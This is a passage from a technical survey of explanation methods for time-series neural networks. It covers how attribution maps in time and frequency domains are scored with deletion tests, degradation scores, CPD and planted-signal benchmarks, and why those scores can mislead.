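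Deleting the top component changed the seizure probability by 0.178 on average, compared with 0.008 for a random component. Keeping only the top component changed it by 0.070, compared with 0.440 for a random one. These results suggest that a single component often contains most of the evidence. But the components are estimates, and ICA assumes that the sources are stationary (their statistical properties don't change over time), which may not be true while a seizure is developing.

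Kechris and colleagues split a synthetic series into a rising trend and a repeating seasonal pattern, then explained the predictions of TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, in terms of these two components. One step ahead, the method attributed 7.5 units of the forecast to the trend and −1.96 to the season, close to the true values. Further ahead, the trend's contribution was 21% off and the season's 5.1%, so most of the forecast error came from the trend. A map over time points could not have shown this, although the result comes from one synthetic series.

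The scores for trend and season also depend on how the series is decomposed. Since the two parts add up to the series, the gradient at each step is the same for both, and each part's score is proportional to its distance from the baseline. If a different decomposition moved a constant from the season to the trend, their scores would change even though the series and the forecast stayed the same.

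### The analyst chooses the vocabulary

All these methods require someone to choose the explanation's domain, such as frequency or trend, in advance. Brüsch and colleagues note in *FreqRISE* that experts have to make this choice because no existing method can estimate the correct domain. Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice can produce maps that look clean but mislead.

Rezaei and Liu suggest choosing the domain with the sparsest map, where a few entries hold most of the score. Sparse maps are easier to read, but their sparsity may come from the signal rather than from the network. Suppose a network returns only the reading at step 300, and its input is a pure 1 Hz wave that peaks at that step. The frequency map has a single bar at 1 Hz, as it did for the two-filter classifier, even though this network doesn't use frequency.

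Showing several maps helps. For the step-300 network, the time map would mark only step 300. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (Rezaei, Halev and Liu, 2025) gives an example of a series with both a shapelet and a strong wave. The time map marks the shapelet and the frequency map marks the wave, so a reader who sees only one map misses one of the two features.

They propose a test for such cases, based on the uncertainty principle. If a series of length N has N_t non-zero readings and its Fourier transform has N_f non-zero entries, then

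N_t · N_f ≥ N

A series and its transform therefore can't both be concentrated on a few entries. Rezaei and colleagues apply this rule to the two maps, using a version that tolerates small values. If both maps are too concentrated, they conclude that the maps show different features.

A flagged pair of maps doesn't prove that the network uses two features, because an attribution map in one domain need not be the Fourier transform of the map in the other. The maps for the step-300 network break the rule by marking one step and one wave, yet the network uses only one feature. The results for LIME also suggest false alarms, since on two of the networks the test flagged at least 78% of the samples in every group that contained only a shapelet or only a wave. A flagged pair is still a good reason to look at both maps.

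Even a complete set of maps can't show which domain the network works in. For example, one program could return the reading at step 300 directly, while another could compute the Fourier transform and add up the heights of all the waves at step 300. The two programs give the same output for every input, so Cross-domain Integrated Gradients gives them identical maps in every domain, although only the second computes frequencies.

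## Scoring explanations by removing inputs

Different methods often produce different maps for the same prediction, and real recordings have no labels showing which inputs the network used. Researchers therefore usually compare maps with a deletion test, which replaces the inputs a map ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. If the network relied on those inputs, its confidence should fall quickly.

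### The deletion test and the degradation score

The test works as follows:

1. Rank all T × D values by their scores in the map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked values, for example 2% of the series at a time, with zeros, averages, noise or some other filler.
3. After each step, run the network again and record the probability of the class it originally predicted.
4. Plot these probabilities against the share of the series replaced. A smaller area under the curve means a better score.

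Some versions record accuracy instead of the predicted class's probability. Jang and colleagues object that accuracy depends on the true labels, so the test evaluates the data rather than the model. For example, the network that detects electrical hum might label a healthy recording "ischaemia" because it contains the hum. Filtering out the hum corrects the label, so accuracy rises instead of falling, and a map that correctly marked the hum gets a bad score.

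A steep fall in probability can also mislead. *Perturbation Effect* (Simic, Sabol and Veas, 2022) argued that the test is unreliable for time series unless it also examines the inputs a map ranks lowest. An extended study, *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025), describes early experiments in which the probability dropped from 1 to 0 after minimal replacements, whether or not the replaced values mattered. The study attributes this to a shift in the data distribution.

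The degradation score guards against this by running the test twice. One run replaces the most relevant values first (MoRF) and the other replaces the least relevant first (LeRF). If p_i is the probability after step i of m, the score is

DS = (1/m) Σ_i (p_i under LeRF − p_i under MoRF)

The score ranges from −1 to 1. A positive score means that the high-ranked values affected the output more than the low-ranked ones, and zero means that the order made no difference.

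Suppose a network gives an ECG a 0.9 probability of ischaemia, and the test has four steps. The table compares a suitable replacement for the removed inputs with one that disrupts the network's prediction as soon as it appears anywhere in the ECG.

| Replacement | MoRF probabilities | LeRF probabilities | MoRF average | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
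| Confusing | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The second result looks better on the MoRF curve alone because its average is lower. The degradation score reveals the problem, but a score of zero doesn't show whether the map or the replacement caused it.

If the two runs replace everything with a constant, they end with the same series, so the early steps are the most informative. Šimić and colleagues therefore give early differences more weight in the score. They combine this score with a measure of how consistently a method separates important from unimportant values across a dataset.

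*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists two variants that need only one replacement step. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when the top-ranked inputs are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those inputs remain. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) compares a map's ranking with a random order instead of the reverse order. *NVExplain* (2026), also about forecasting, still replaces the top-ranked past values with each channel's average.

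*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) explains image classifiers by directly optimising the area under deletion and insertion curves. An insertion test starts with every input replaced and restores the highest-ranked inputs first. When a method optimises this score, a high score is no longer independent evidence that its maps are faithful.

### Retraining after removal

ROAR (remove and retrain), a 2019 method for image classifiers, addresses the distribution shift by retraining. It replaces the top-ranked inputs in both the training and the test data, trains a new network from scratch and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new network's training data contains such replacements, they should no longer lower accuracy simply by being out of distribution.

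But ROAR tests a different model from the one the map explains. In the earlier example with 100 test recordings, the network that detects the hum labels 95 correctly, and the ST segment alone would be enough to label all 100 correctly. A faithful map of that network marks the hum. ROAR removes the hum and trains a new network, which can learn to use the ST segment and reach 100%. Accuracy then rises by five points even though ROAR removed the only evidence the original network used, so the faithful map gets a poor score.

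Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, make this objection in general terms, arguing that ROAR measures properties of the dataset, such as how much redundant information it holds about the classes. Those measurements could help a hospital decide which leads to stop recording, but they don't test an explanation of an existing network.

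### Training with random corruption

Turbé and colleagues instead train the network on corrupted data from the start, so that the same network can be explained and tested. For each training batch, they choose a random share of the series, between 0 and 80%, and replace it with noise drawn from N(0, 1) in blocks of 1 to 7 time steps. The deletion test later uses the same kind of noise, so its inputs should resemble the training data.

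They trained a bidirectional LSTM, a convolutional network and a transformer on ECGs, engine noise (FordA) and a synthetic dataset with six channels of 500 steps. Every synthetic channel contains a slow wave. Two channels, chosen at random for each series, also contain a faster wave that lasts 100 steps, and the class depends on the sum of the two fast frequencies. The other four channels may contain square waves as distractions. The network therefore has to combine evidence from two channels. The benchmark by Ismail and colleagues, which uses a constant shift in a block of values, doesn't require this.

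Their first metric starts from the relative drop in the predicted probability, S, when the test turns x into x̄:

S̃ = (S(x) − S(x̄)) / S(x)

They replace only values with positive scores, highest first, and plot S̃ against the share of the whole series replaced. Once no positive scores remain, they extend the curve as a flat line to 100%. The area under it, A_top, is large if replacing a few values causes a large drop. The second metric also uses A_bottom, the area when the lowest positive scores go first:

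F1S̃ = A_top (1 − A_bottom) / [A_top + (1 − A_bottom)]

This resembles a harmonic mean but lacks the usual factor of 2, so its maximum is 0.5 rather than 1. The best transformer result on the synthetic data, 0.303, is therefore about 61% of the maximum.

The table gives A_top for the transformer. GradientSHAP averages gradients over random baselines, and Shapley sampling adds readings one at a time in random orders.

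| Method | Synthetic | FordA | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.943 | 0.650 | 0.619 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.943 | 0.382 | 0.584 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.929 | 0.438 | 0.581 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.800 | 0.330 | 0.539 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.652 | 0.309 | 0.441 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.362 | 0.272 | 0.150 |
| Random order | 0.407 | 0.248 | 0.156 |

Shapley sampling was best or tied for best in eight of the nine combinations of three networks and three datasets. The exception was the convolutional network on ECGs, where DeepSHAP scored 0.465 and Shapley sampling 0.341. Shapley sampling also took the most computation of the six methods.

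KernelSHAP scored below the random order in four of the nine combinations, although the paper states that removing the top-ranked values always caused a larger drop than removing random ones. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same quantity, so the gap between them probably comes from how they estimate it. When 3,000 readings are treated as separate players, KernelSHAP's scores can be mostly noise if it samples a limited number of coalitions. This result is a reason to be cautious about using KernelSHAP on single readings, but it isn't evidence against Shapley values.

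### Rankings, shares and an ECG example

A map might rank inputs correctly but assign them relevance in the wrong proportions. To check this, Turbé and colleagues compared the share of positive relevance removed with the resulting drop in output, measured as a share of the drop from removing all readings with positive relevance. If the top 10% of readings hold 40% of the positive relevance, removing them should cause 40% of that total drop.

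None of the methods followed this rule. Turbé and colleagues conclude that the scores can be used to rank readings but not to measure their shares of the output. A reading with a score of 0.1 out of a total of 1 probably matters more than one with 0.05, but it doesn't necessarily account for 10% of the prediction.

Even correctly calculated scores can fail this way when inputs interact. In the earlier example of leads V5 and V6, each lead gets half of the relevance whether one lead alone is enough for the label "ischaemia" or both are needed. Removing one lead causes none of the drop in the first case and all of it in the second, so no fixed score per lead can predict the effect of every removal.

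Turbé and colleagues also show maps for a transformer that detects right bundle branch block, a conduction disorder visible in the QRS complex. The map from Shapley sampling marked one compact region, which lay almost entirely in one lead and matched a shape that cardiologists look for. They infer that the network relies almost entirely on that lead, although cardiologists commonly use criteria in other leads too. KernelSHAP's map was scattered.

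The match with cardiology is weak evidence because it measures plausibility. For the same disorder, Gumpfer and colleagues' control map, which used no model, also placed most of its weight in the correct region. The claim about a single lead is more useful because it can be tested. If it is true, the label should stay the same when noise replaces all the other leads, and this network has learned to handle noise.

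### What corrupted training leaves open

These results apply only to networks trained with corruption. Šimić and colleagues point out that someone choosing an explanation method for an existing network usually can't retrain it. A copy trained on corrupted data may also work differently from the original. Training with noise that can hide up to 80% of a recording encourages a network to use the same evidence from several leads, while a network trained on clean ECGs can rely on one.

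The test can still produce unfamiliar inputs, because it can arrange the noise in ways the model has rarely seen. During training, noise falls at random in short blocks, each at most 14 milliseconds long in an ECG with 500 readings a second. A deletion test guided by a good map might replace every QRS complex with noise and leave everything else clean, which random blocks would rarely do.

Zheng and colleagues describe detecting such inputs by estimating the probability density of the real data and flagging altered series that fall where the density is low. This would be hard to do reliably for a 12-lead ECG with 60,000 values, and a series that is not flagged may still contain the evidence that the alteration was supposed to remove.

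### When the replacement resembles a class

A neutral replacement would be a value that the network doesn't associate with any class. Zero is the most common choice, but *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (2019) warned that a zero can itself indicate an anomaly. On a healthy ECG, by contrast, a flat ST segment at zero is a sign of health. In both cases, replacing inputs with zero adds evidence for a class when the test is supposed to remove evidence.

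Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, compared seven attribution methods and 16 ways of replacing input values. They replaced increasing shares of each series, from the top 1% of attribution scores to the top 75%, and counted how many predicted labels changed. The table shows some results for FordA, which has 3,601 training series and two classes.

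| Replacement | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single readings set to zero | 1,744 | 1,746 | 2,029 | 1,743 |
| Single readings set unusually high | 1,744 | 1,743 | 1,606 | 1,743 |
| Stretches set to zero | 1,743 | 1,789 | 1,807 | 1,743 |
| Stretches set unusually low | 2,088 | 1,768 | 1,639 | 2,049 |

Occlusion scores best in the first and third rows, and the plain gradient scores best in the fourth. Schlegel and Keim conclude that one replacement isn't enough to compare methods and recommend combining several. They rank KernelSHAP best overall, but Turbé and colleagues found it close to random on the same dataset with different networks and a different replacement.

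For all nine replacements of single readings, every method except occlusion changed between 1,743 and 1,746 labels. One class makes up 48.7% of these series, or about 1,754, and the network labelled 99% of the training series correctly. The test therefore probably changed the label of almost every series in that class and left the other class's labels unchanged, whichever readings the maps ranked highest. If so, most of the table measures which class the network assigns to heavily damaged series. Combining the nine replacements wouldn't help, because they all have the same fault.

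Schlegel and Keim noticed something similar on FordB, a noisier version of the dataset. They suspect that the network learned to recognise one class by a certain range of values and assigned everything else to the other class, like an outlier detector. They deliberately examined networks that overfitted the training data, so the effect may be weaker in networks that overfit less.

For ECGs, *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) replaces the top-ranked readings with a line between their neighbours plus a little noise. This avoids most abrupt drops to zero. But if the neighbours also belong to a lowered ST segment, the line stays low and only the noise alters the evidence.

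### A score for the weaker class

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, measured how common this problem is. They tested five attribution methods on four single-channel datasets with two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, and replaced up to half of each series. For two classes, their class-adjusted score subtracts a penalty from the mean degradation score:

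DS_c = mean DS − α · ½ |DS₁ − DS₀|

DS₁ and DS₀ are the average scores of the two classes, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With more than two classes, the penalty averages the differences over all pairs. When α = 1 and two classes are equally common, the adjusted score is always the lower of the two class scores, because subtracting half the difference from the average leaves the smaller number. For example, if one class scores 1 and the other 0, the mean and the penalty are both 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0.

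The table shows InceptionTime with zero as the replacement. ElectricDevices has seven classes and the other datasets have two.

| Dataset | Integrated Gradients: DS | Adjusted | Occlusion: DS | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.173 | 0.000 | 0.205 | −0.001 |
| FordB | 0.091 | 0.013 | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| Wafer | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.278 | 0.016 |
| ElectricDevices | 0.187 | 0.118 | 0.269 | 0.162 |

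On the first three datasets, almost the whole score came from one class. For Integrated Gradients on FordA, the two classes must have averaged about 0.35 and 0. The difference between classes was smaller on ElectricDevices, but Baer and colleagues note that averaging over many pairs of classes may hide large differences in a few pairs.

The replacements with the best ordinary scores often had the largest gaps between classes. Baer and colleagues also tried constant replacements from −2 to 2 on data with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For the same InceptionTime network and occlusion maps on FordB, changing the constant from −1 to 0.5 changed the sign of the adjusted score, from −0.076 to 0.039.

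Šimić and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion from a wider comparison of 12 attribution methods, 23 ways of replacing inputs and five network designs. No attribution method or replacement was best in every case, and the right replacement depended on both the data and what the model had learned. The size of the replaced regions mattered less. Šimić and colleagues therefore use several replacements and weight each by how well it suits the model and dataset.

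The class-adjusted score reveals the imbalance but doesn't correct it. A network may label an ECG "healthy" because it detects no signs of disease, in which case replacing parts of the ECG with flat or average values won't lower the probability of that label. Even a perfect map would then score zero for that class, and the adjusted score would also be zero. Testing the "healthy" label requires a replacement that introduces signs of disease, such as a stretch from an ischaemic patient's ECG. Baer and colleagues similarly suggest testing each series with several replacements that push it towards different classes.

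### Deletion scores and known answers

A gap in scores between classes could also arise because the maps really are better for one class than for the other. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* by building eight synthetic datasets in which they knew where the evidence was. Each series has 150 steps of random noise with one pattern (a raised level, a pulse, a wave or a rising trend) added at a random position. In four datasets the pattern is twice as tall in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it is twice as long, at 60 steps instead of 30.

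They applied the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion to ResNet and InceptionTime, and scored every map in two ways. One was the degradation score, with either zeros or noise as the replacement. The other was the area under the precision-recall curve, AUC-PR, for finding the steps that contain the pattern. A random map does better on this measure when the pattern is longer, so they adjusted it:

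AUC-PR′ = (AUC-PR − q) / (1 − q)

where q is the share of the series that the pattern covers. A random map then scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

The maps were better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets when scored against the known answers, but better for class 0 in six of the eight when scored by degradation. Within each class and dataset, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, where 1 would mean that both ranked the maps in the same order.

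One possible reason for the class gap is the design of the data. Every training series contains a pattern, and the classes differ only in its height or length. If the test removes the pattern completely, it leaves pure noise, which the network never saw in training, even though each replacement value looks realistic. The network must still assign a class. If it assigns class 1 to pure noise, removing the inputs that a good map highlights will change the label of a class 0 series but not of a class 1 series. The gap would then appear even if the maps were equally good for both classes.

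The known answers are also an imperfect standard because, as Baer and colleagues acknowledge, a network may use only part of a pattern, such as the edges of a raised level. A map that marks only those edges would be faithful but score badly against the known answers. The low correlations therefore don't show which score is wrong, but they are evidence that a high deletion score is a poor sign that a map has found the pattern that separates the classes, even in data this simple.

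### Effects that cancel

Even with a good replacement, a deletion test that removes many inputs at once can miss important ones if their effects cancel out. Suppose the probability of ischaemia is a sum of separate contributions, and four inputs contribute +0.3, −0.3, +0.05 and +0.05. One map ranks them correctly by size, and another puts the two small ones first. The table shows the result of removing each map's top two inputs.

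| Map | Inputs removed | Change when removed together | Sum of changes when removed one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ranking | +0.3 and −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Wrong ranking | +0.05 and +0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 |

Removing the inputs together makes the wrong map look better. Jang and colleagues, who introduced the TIMING attribution method, argue that this flaw has favoured methods that find only inputs with effects in one direction. They propose two scores that add up the changes along the way. Let x↑_k be the series after removing the k values with the largest absolute scores, and x↓_k the series after removing the k smallest. For K removals in total,

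CPD(x) = Σ_{k=0}^{K−1} ‖F(x↑_k) − F(x↑_{k+1})‖₁

CPP(x) = Σ_{k=0}^{K−1} ‖F(x↓_k) − F(x↓_{k+1})‖₁

CPD stands for cumulative prediction difference, and higher is better. CPP stands for cumulative prediction preservation, and lower is better, because removing unimportant values should barely change the prediction. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes over all classes. With two classes, every change counts twice, because one probability rises by as much as the other falls. The correct map in the example therefore has a CPD of 1.2.

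The new score changed the ranking of the methods on MIMIC-III, the intensive-care dataset. The second column of the table shows the share of patients whose predicted label stayed the same when the top 10% of values were removed together, so lower is better. The third shows CPD over 50 removals. Both tests used a recurrent network that predicts death in hospital.

| Method | Labels unchanged | CPD |
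|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, ranked by signed score | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| Integrated Gradients, ranked by absolute score | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |

The two rows for Integrated Gradients use the same maps. Ranking by signed score means removing only values that support the prediction, so their effects add up and more labels change. That version scores best on the ordinary test but falls behind on CPD.

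Extrmask scores higher than unsigned Integrated Gradients when the test removes values together, and lower when it removes them one at a time. The gap can be large when values are removed together: with 20% removed, comprehensiveness was 0.234 for Extrmask and 0.001 for Integrated Gradients. The CPD test removes a small number of values one at a time, but Integrated Gradients still scored higher when Jang and colleagues raised the number to 10% of the values. With zeros as the replacement, CPD was 0.549 for Integrated Gradients and 0.305 for Extrmask. With averages, it was 0.243 and 0.154.

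TimeX++ scores poorly on both measures in the table, so cancellation can't explain its low rank. The old score is still valid alongside the new one, because someone who wants a small set of values that together support the label has a good reason to remove them together.

### Whether a running sum rewards volatility

CPD adds up every movement of the output, even if the next one reverses it, so a network whose output jumps at any replacement would give any map a high CPD. The movements on MIMIC-III were small enough to make this a concern. A CPD of 0.342 over 50 removals means that the predicted risk of death moved by about 0.0034 per removal on average. If replacing any value shifted the risk by 0.002, a random map would reach 0.2, about as much as Extrmask.

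CPP provides a partial check, because general instability would raise it too. Jang and colleagues found that removing values that Extrmask and ContraLSP ranked as unimportant could change the predictions considerably. They explain that these methods tend to give a score of zero to values that oppose the prediction. The result supports the claim that the masks miss something, and instability alone would be hard to accept as the explanation because it would affect all the methods. Removing values in a random order would still be a useful control, since it would show how large a CPD the network produces for an uninformative map.

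The order of removal also matters. Suppose the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) with z = 0, two inputs each contribute +2 to z, and two each contribute −2. All four are equally important, so any order is a correct ranking. Removing both positive inputs first takes the probability from 0.5 to 0.12 and then 0.02, and removing the negative inputs brings it back to 0.12 and then 0.5, for a total change of 0.96. Alternating between positive and negative inputs moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.12 and back twice, for a total change of 1.52. The second order scores 58% higher because it keeps z in the range where the probability is most sensitive to it.

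Jang and colleagues themselves warn that alternating positive and negative values can inflate the score, and say that signed methods should not use the signs to order the inputs. This rule prevents deliberate manipulation, but signs can still alternate by chance in a ranking by absolute size.

CPD also depends on which values replace the removed inputs. On MIMIC-III, Integrated Gradients scored more than twice as high with zeros as with averages. Removing single values one at a time can also create many abrupt jumps in a smooth signal such as an ECG, and CPD's running sum includes the change in the network's output from each jump.

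Finally, CPD, like the degradation score, disagrees with known answers. On Switch-Feature, a synthetic dataset used to test TIMING, Extrmask had a precision of 0.978 and a recall of 0.745, against 0.926 and 0.434 for TIMING, but TIMING had the higher CPD (0.208 against 0.174). Jang and colleagues interpret this as Extrmask finding the planted features but explaining the model less well. That may be right, since a network need not use every planted feature, but a flaw in CPD could produce the same numbers. The difference in recall is also hard to interpret, because the measure used gives higher scores to nearly binary maps like those of Extrmask.

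## How the methods compare in head-to-head tests

Some methods can be ruled out before looking at any benchmark, because they need more access to the network or more computing time than is available. The table compares the main families of methods and, where input size matters, uses the example ECG of 60,000 values.

| Family | Access needed | What it returns | Model runs per explanation | Signed? | Main weakness |
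|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradients | Attribution map | 1 backward pass | Yes | Misses inputs whose effect has levelled off |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Attribution map | 20 to 300 backward passes | Yes | Depends on the baseline |
| DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation | The network's layers | Attribution map | 1 backward pass | Yes | Equivalent networks can get different maps |
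| dCAM | A network trained on stacked channels | Attribution map | 100 stacked inputs | Not by channel | Can't explain an existing network |
| Occlusion | Outputs | Attribution map | 600 for 100-step windows | Yes | Misses redundant evidence |
| Sampled Shapley values, LIME | Outputs | Scores for readings or segments | Hundreds to many thousands | Yes | Depends on the segments and replacements |
| Masks fitted to one series | Gradients | Mask | About 1,000 steps for Dynamask | No | Hides whether evidence supports or opposes the label |
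| Trained mask generators | Weights or gradients | Mask | 1 after training | No | The explainer can use evidence that the network ignores |
| Rules and trees | Outputs | Conditions for a label | Many, or one per series in a dataset | By class | Can match the labels for other reasons |
| Nearest examples | Activations | Training series | 1, after a pass over the training data | No | Doesn't show why the series are similar |
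| Counterfactuals | Outputs, sometimes gradients | A changed series | 1 after training, or a long search | Shows the direction of change | Gives one valid answer among several |
| Frequency methods | Outputs or gradients | Scores for frequencies | 1 to 10,000 | Some | The analyst chooses the domain |

The benchmarks below mostly compare attribution maps, since rules, examples and counterfactuals don't give each reading a score.

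### Twelve methods on one network

Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Time to Focus*, compared twelve methods at their default settings. They trained one convolutional design on six datasets and explained 100 test series from each. No method was best on every measure.

One test started from a series of zeros, restored the highest-ranked readings first, and measured how much of the series had to be restored before 90% of the network's predictions matched its original ones. Another measured how much a map changed when the input changed slightly. Lower is better in every column of the table. The FaceDetection dataset has 144 channels. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network.

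| Method | FordA: data needed | FaceDetection: data needed | FordA: change in map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 33% | 2% | 0.040 |
| Occlusion | 43% | 16% | 0.025 |
| Feature ablation (occlusion of single readings) | 44% | 25% | 0.046 |
| Dynamask | 50% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 65% | 68% | 0.554 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70% | 63% | 0.091 |
| Plain gradient | 88% | 48% | 0.076 |
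| KernelSHAP | 90% | 70% | 0.888 |

The FaceDetection column deserves less weight because the network's F1 score on that two-class test set was only 0.60. The last column partly measures random sampling. Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP draw new coalitions on each run, so their maps would differ somewhat even for the same input.

Mercier and colleagues also measured infidelity, the error when a map is used to predict how the output responds to random changes in the input. They conclude that gradient methods do slightly better on it, but from their figures the differences appear to be mostly noise. Feature ablation and a related method, feature permutation, had identical results to the last digit in three other tests, so they almost certainly produced the same maps. Yet their infidelity scores on a heartbeat dataset were 0.846 and 0.795, a gap nearly as wide as the full range across all twelve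 methods (0.790 to 0.846).

The study measured disagreement by comparing methods' maps of the same series. For one measure, it divided the number of readings in both maps' top 10% by the number in either map's top 10%. Two unrelated maps would score about 0.05. KernelSHAP agreed least with the other methods, and Dynamask and LIME also agreed little with the rest. Low agreement doesn't show which map is wrong, but a method that agrees with no other needs independent evidence in its favour.

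### Randomised weights, stability and localisation

An attribution map should depend on what the network learned. To check this, researchers replace trained weights with random numbers and compare the new map with the old one. When Mercier and colleagues randomised the upper layers, the rank correlation with the original map dropped by 0.5 or more for most methods but stayed high for guided backpropagation.

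*Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) compared nine methods on six classification datasets and two convolutional networks, and found the same weakness. Guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and a guided version of Grad-CAM often produced similar maps before and after randomisation. This makes guided backpropagation's lead in the table above hard to interpret. Its maps may mark distinctive shapes that the early layers respond to, whether or not the later layers use them. If those shapes carry the class information, restoring them would still restore many predictions.

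Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence, because a map of random numbers passes it too. Löffler and colleagues use six kinds of test, and a useless map can do well on most of them.

| Test | What it measures | A useless map that does well |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised weights | Whether the map changes when the weights do | New random scores each time |
| Small input changes | Whether the map stays nearly the same | The same map for every input |
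| Stability within a class | Whether series of one class get similar maps | The same map for every input |
| Sensitivity to class | Whether the most and least likely classes get different maps | Separate random scores for each class |
| Localisation | Whether the highlights fall in a labelled segment | A copy of the label's position |

The sixth test is deletion. Scores on the six tests barely correlated across the experiments, so averaging them would hide how each method did on the individual tests. Grad-CAM distinguished best between classes and did well on deletion. Integrated Gradients passed the randomisation test but tended to give similar maps for the most and least likely classes.

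Löffler and colleagues found KernelSHAP's maps relatively robust to small input changes, but in the other study KernelSHAP had one of the worst stability scores. Differences in the number of samples or the size of the input changes could explain the conflicting results. The robustness test is slow, and it hit a 12-day time limit for one combination of network and dataset.

For localisation, Löffler and colleagues used recordings from an electric screwdriver, in which a network labels every time step. Each labelled segment gets a score of

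α · existence + (1 − α) · overlap

Existence is 1 if any correctly labelled, highly relevant step falls in the segment, and overlap measures how much of the segment such steps cover. If they cover 20 of the segment's 100 steps and α is 0.5, the simplest version gives 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.6. A low score can result from a faulty map, a wrong label or a network that uses evidence outside the segment. The analyst can use the test to distinguish these causes only if the map is already known to be faithful.

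### What planted signals can show

Researchers can also create data in which they know where the class information is. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) is a software package for doing this. It builds each series as x = n + f, where n is a background such as noise and f is a pattern that is zero outside a chosen window. The package records the window and scores explanation maps against it.

The choice of score matters even when the relevant time steps are known. Suppose they form a window covering 30 of 100 steps. A relevance map puts 60% of its relevance on one step inside the window and spreads the rest evenly over the 70 steps outside it.

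- **Pointing game:** the highest score lies inside the window, so the map passes.
- **Relevance mass accuracy:** 60% of the relevance lies inside, so the map scores 0.6.
- **Relevance rank accuracy:** only one of the 30 highest-ranked steps lies inside, so the map scores 0.03.

The larger problem is that the network may not use the information the experimenter planted in the window. Baer warns that a network may exploit unintended differences between the classes. The package's own example may contain such a difference. It plants an upward pulse in one class and an oscillation in the other, then standardises the data. If it standardises each series separately, a pulse that raises the average by 0.4 also lowers every reading outside the pulse by 0.4 before scaling. A network could then recognise the class from the background, and a map that faithfully showed this would score badly.

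The type of planted signal can also change the ranking. *ShapeX* reports that TimeX and TimeX++ did much worse when the planted patterns were as tall as the background than when they were taller. A benchmark with only tall patterns would have made both methods look more reliable.

### Simple baselines on multivariate data

Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, tested whether a simple model could solve three datasets from the benchmark by Ismail and colleagues. Each series had 20 channels and 100 time steps, with the signal in a fixed block of 10 channels by 10 steps. A ridge classifier, which gives every reading a fixed weight and ignores the order of the steps, was 100% accurate on all three datasets. dResNet, the residual convolutional network made for dCAM, was 82% to 100% accurate.

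The map made from the ridge classifier's weights also had a perfect area under the precision-recall curve, while dCAM's scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.63. Serramazza and colleagues therefore advise against using these benchmarks. Their result covers only blocks in a fixed position, where one map can be right for every series, and a block that moved between series would be harder for ridge.

They also used two sets of exercise recordings. One, Military Press, tracks the height of eight body parts during a shoulder exercise. They ranked the channels by averaging the maps over time, then compared this ranking with the accuracy of ROCKET, a classifier built on thousands of random filters, when given one channel at a time.

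| Body part (left and right) | Ranks by single-channel accuracy | SHAP ranks | dCAM ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbows | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 6, 5 |
| Wrists | 4, 3 | 2, 1 | 4, 3 |
| Shoulders | 5, 6 | 5, 6 | 8, 7 |
| Hips | 8, 7 | 8, 7 | 1, 2 |

SHAP's ranking of the channels has a rank correlation of 0.81 with single-channel accuracy. The figure for dCAM is −0.40, although Boniol and colleagues had called it the only viable method of its kind for multivariate series. The difference may come from the models, since SHAP was used to explain ROCKET and dCAM to explain dResNet. If dResNet relied on the hip channels, dCAM's ranking would be right. Replacing those channels and running dResNet again would test whether it did.

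### Single readings or chunks

Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), in *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series*, compared several methods more fairly by applying them to the same models. They used the two-frequency synthetic task from Turbé and colleagues with two empty channels added, but trained the models on clean data. When they replaced readings with standard Gaussian noise, each classifier eventually predicted a single class for every series, and the methods scored almost the same. They therefore tried six ways of replacing readings and averaged the results of those that separated good maps from random ones by at least 15%.

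They also compared scoring every reading separately with scoring chunks, with each channel divided into 5 to 20 equal chunks. The table shows average precision for finding the planted signal; a random map scores 0.052. ConvTran is a transformer, and MiniRocket is a faster variant of ROCKET.

| Classifier | Feature ablation: readings | Feature ablation: chunks | Shapley sampling: readings | Shapley sampling: chunks |
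|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvTran | 0.370 | 0.464 | 0.194 | 0.457 |
| MiniRocket | 0.186 | 0.465 | 0.088 | 0.477 |
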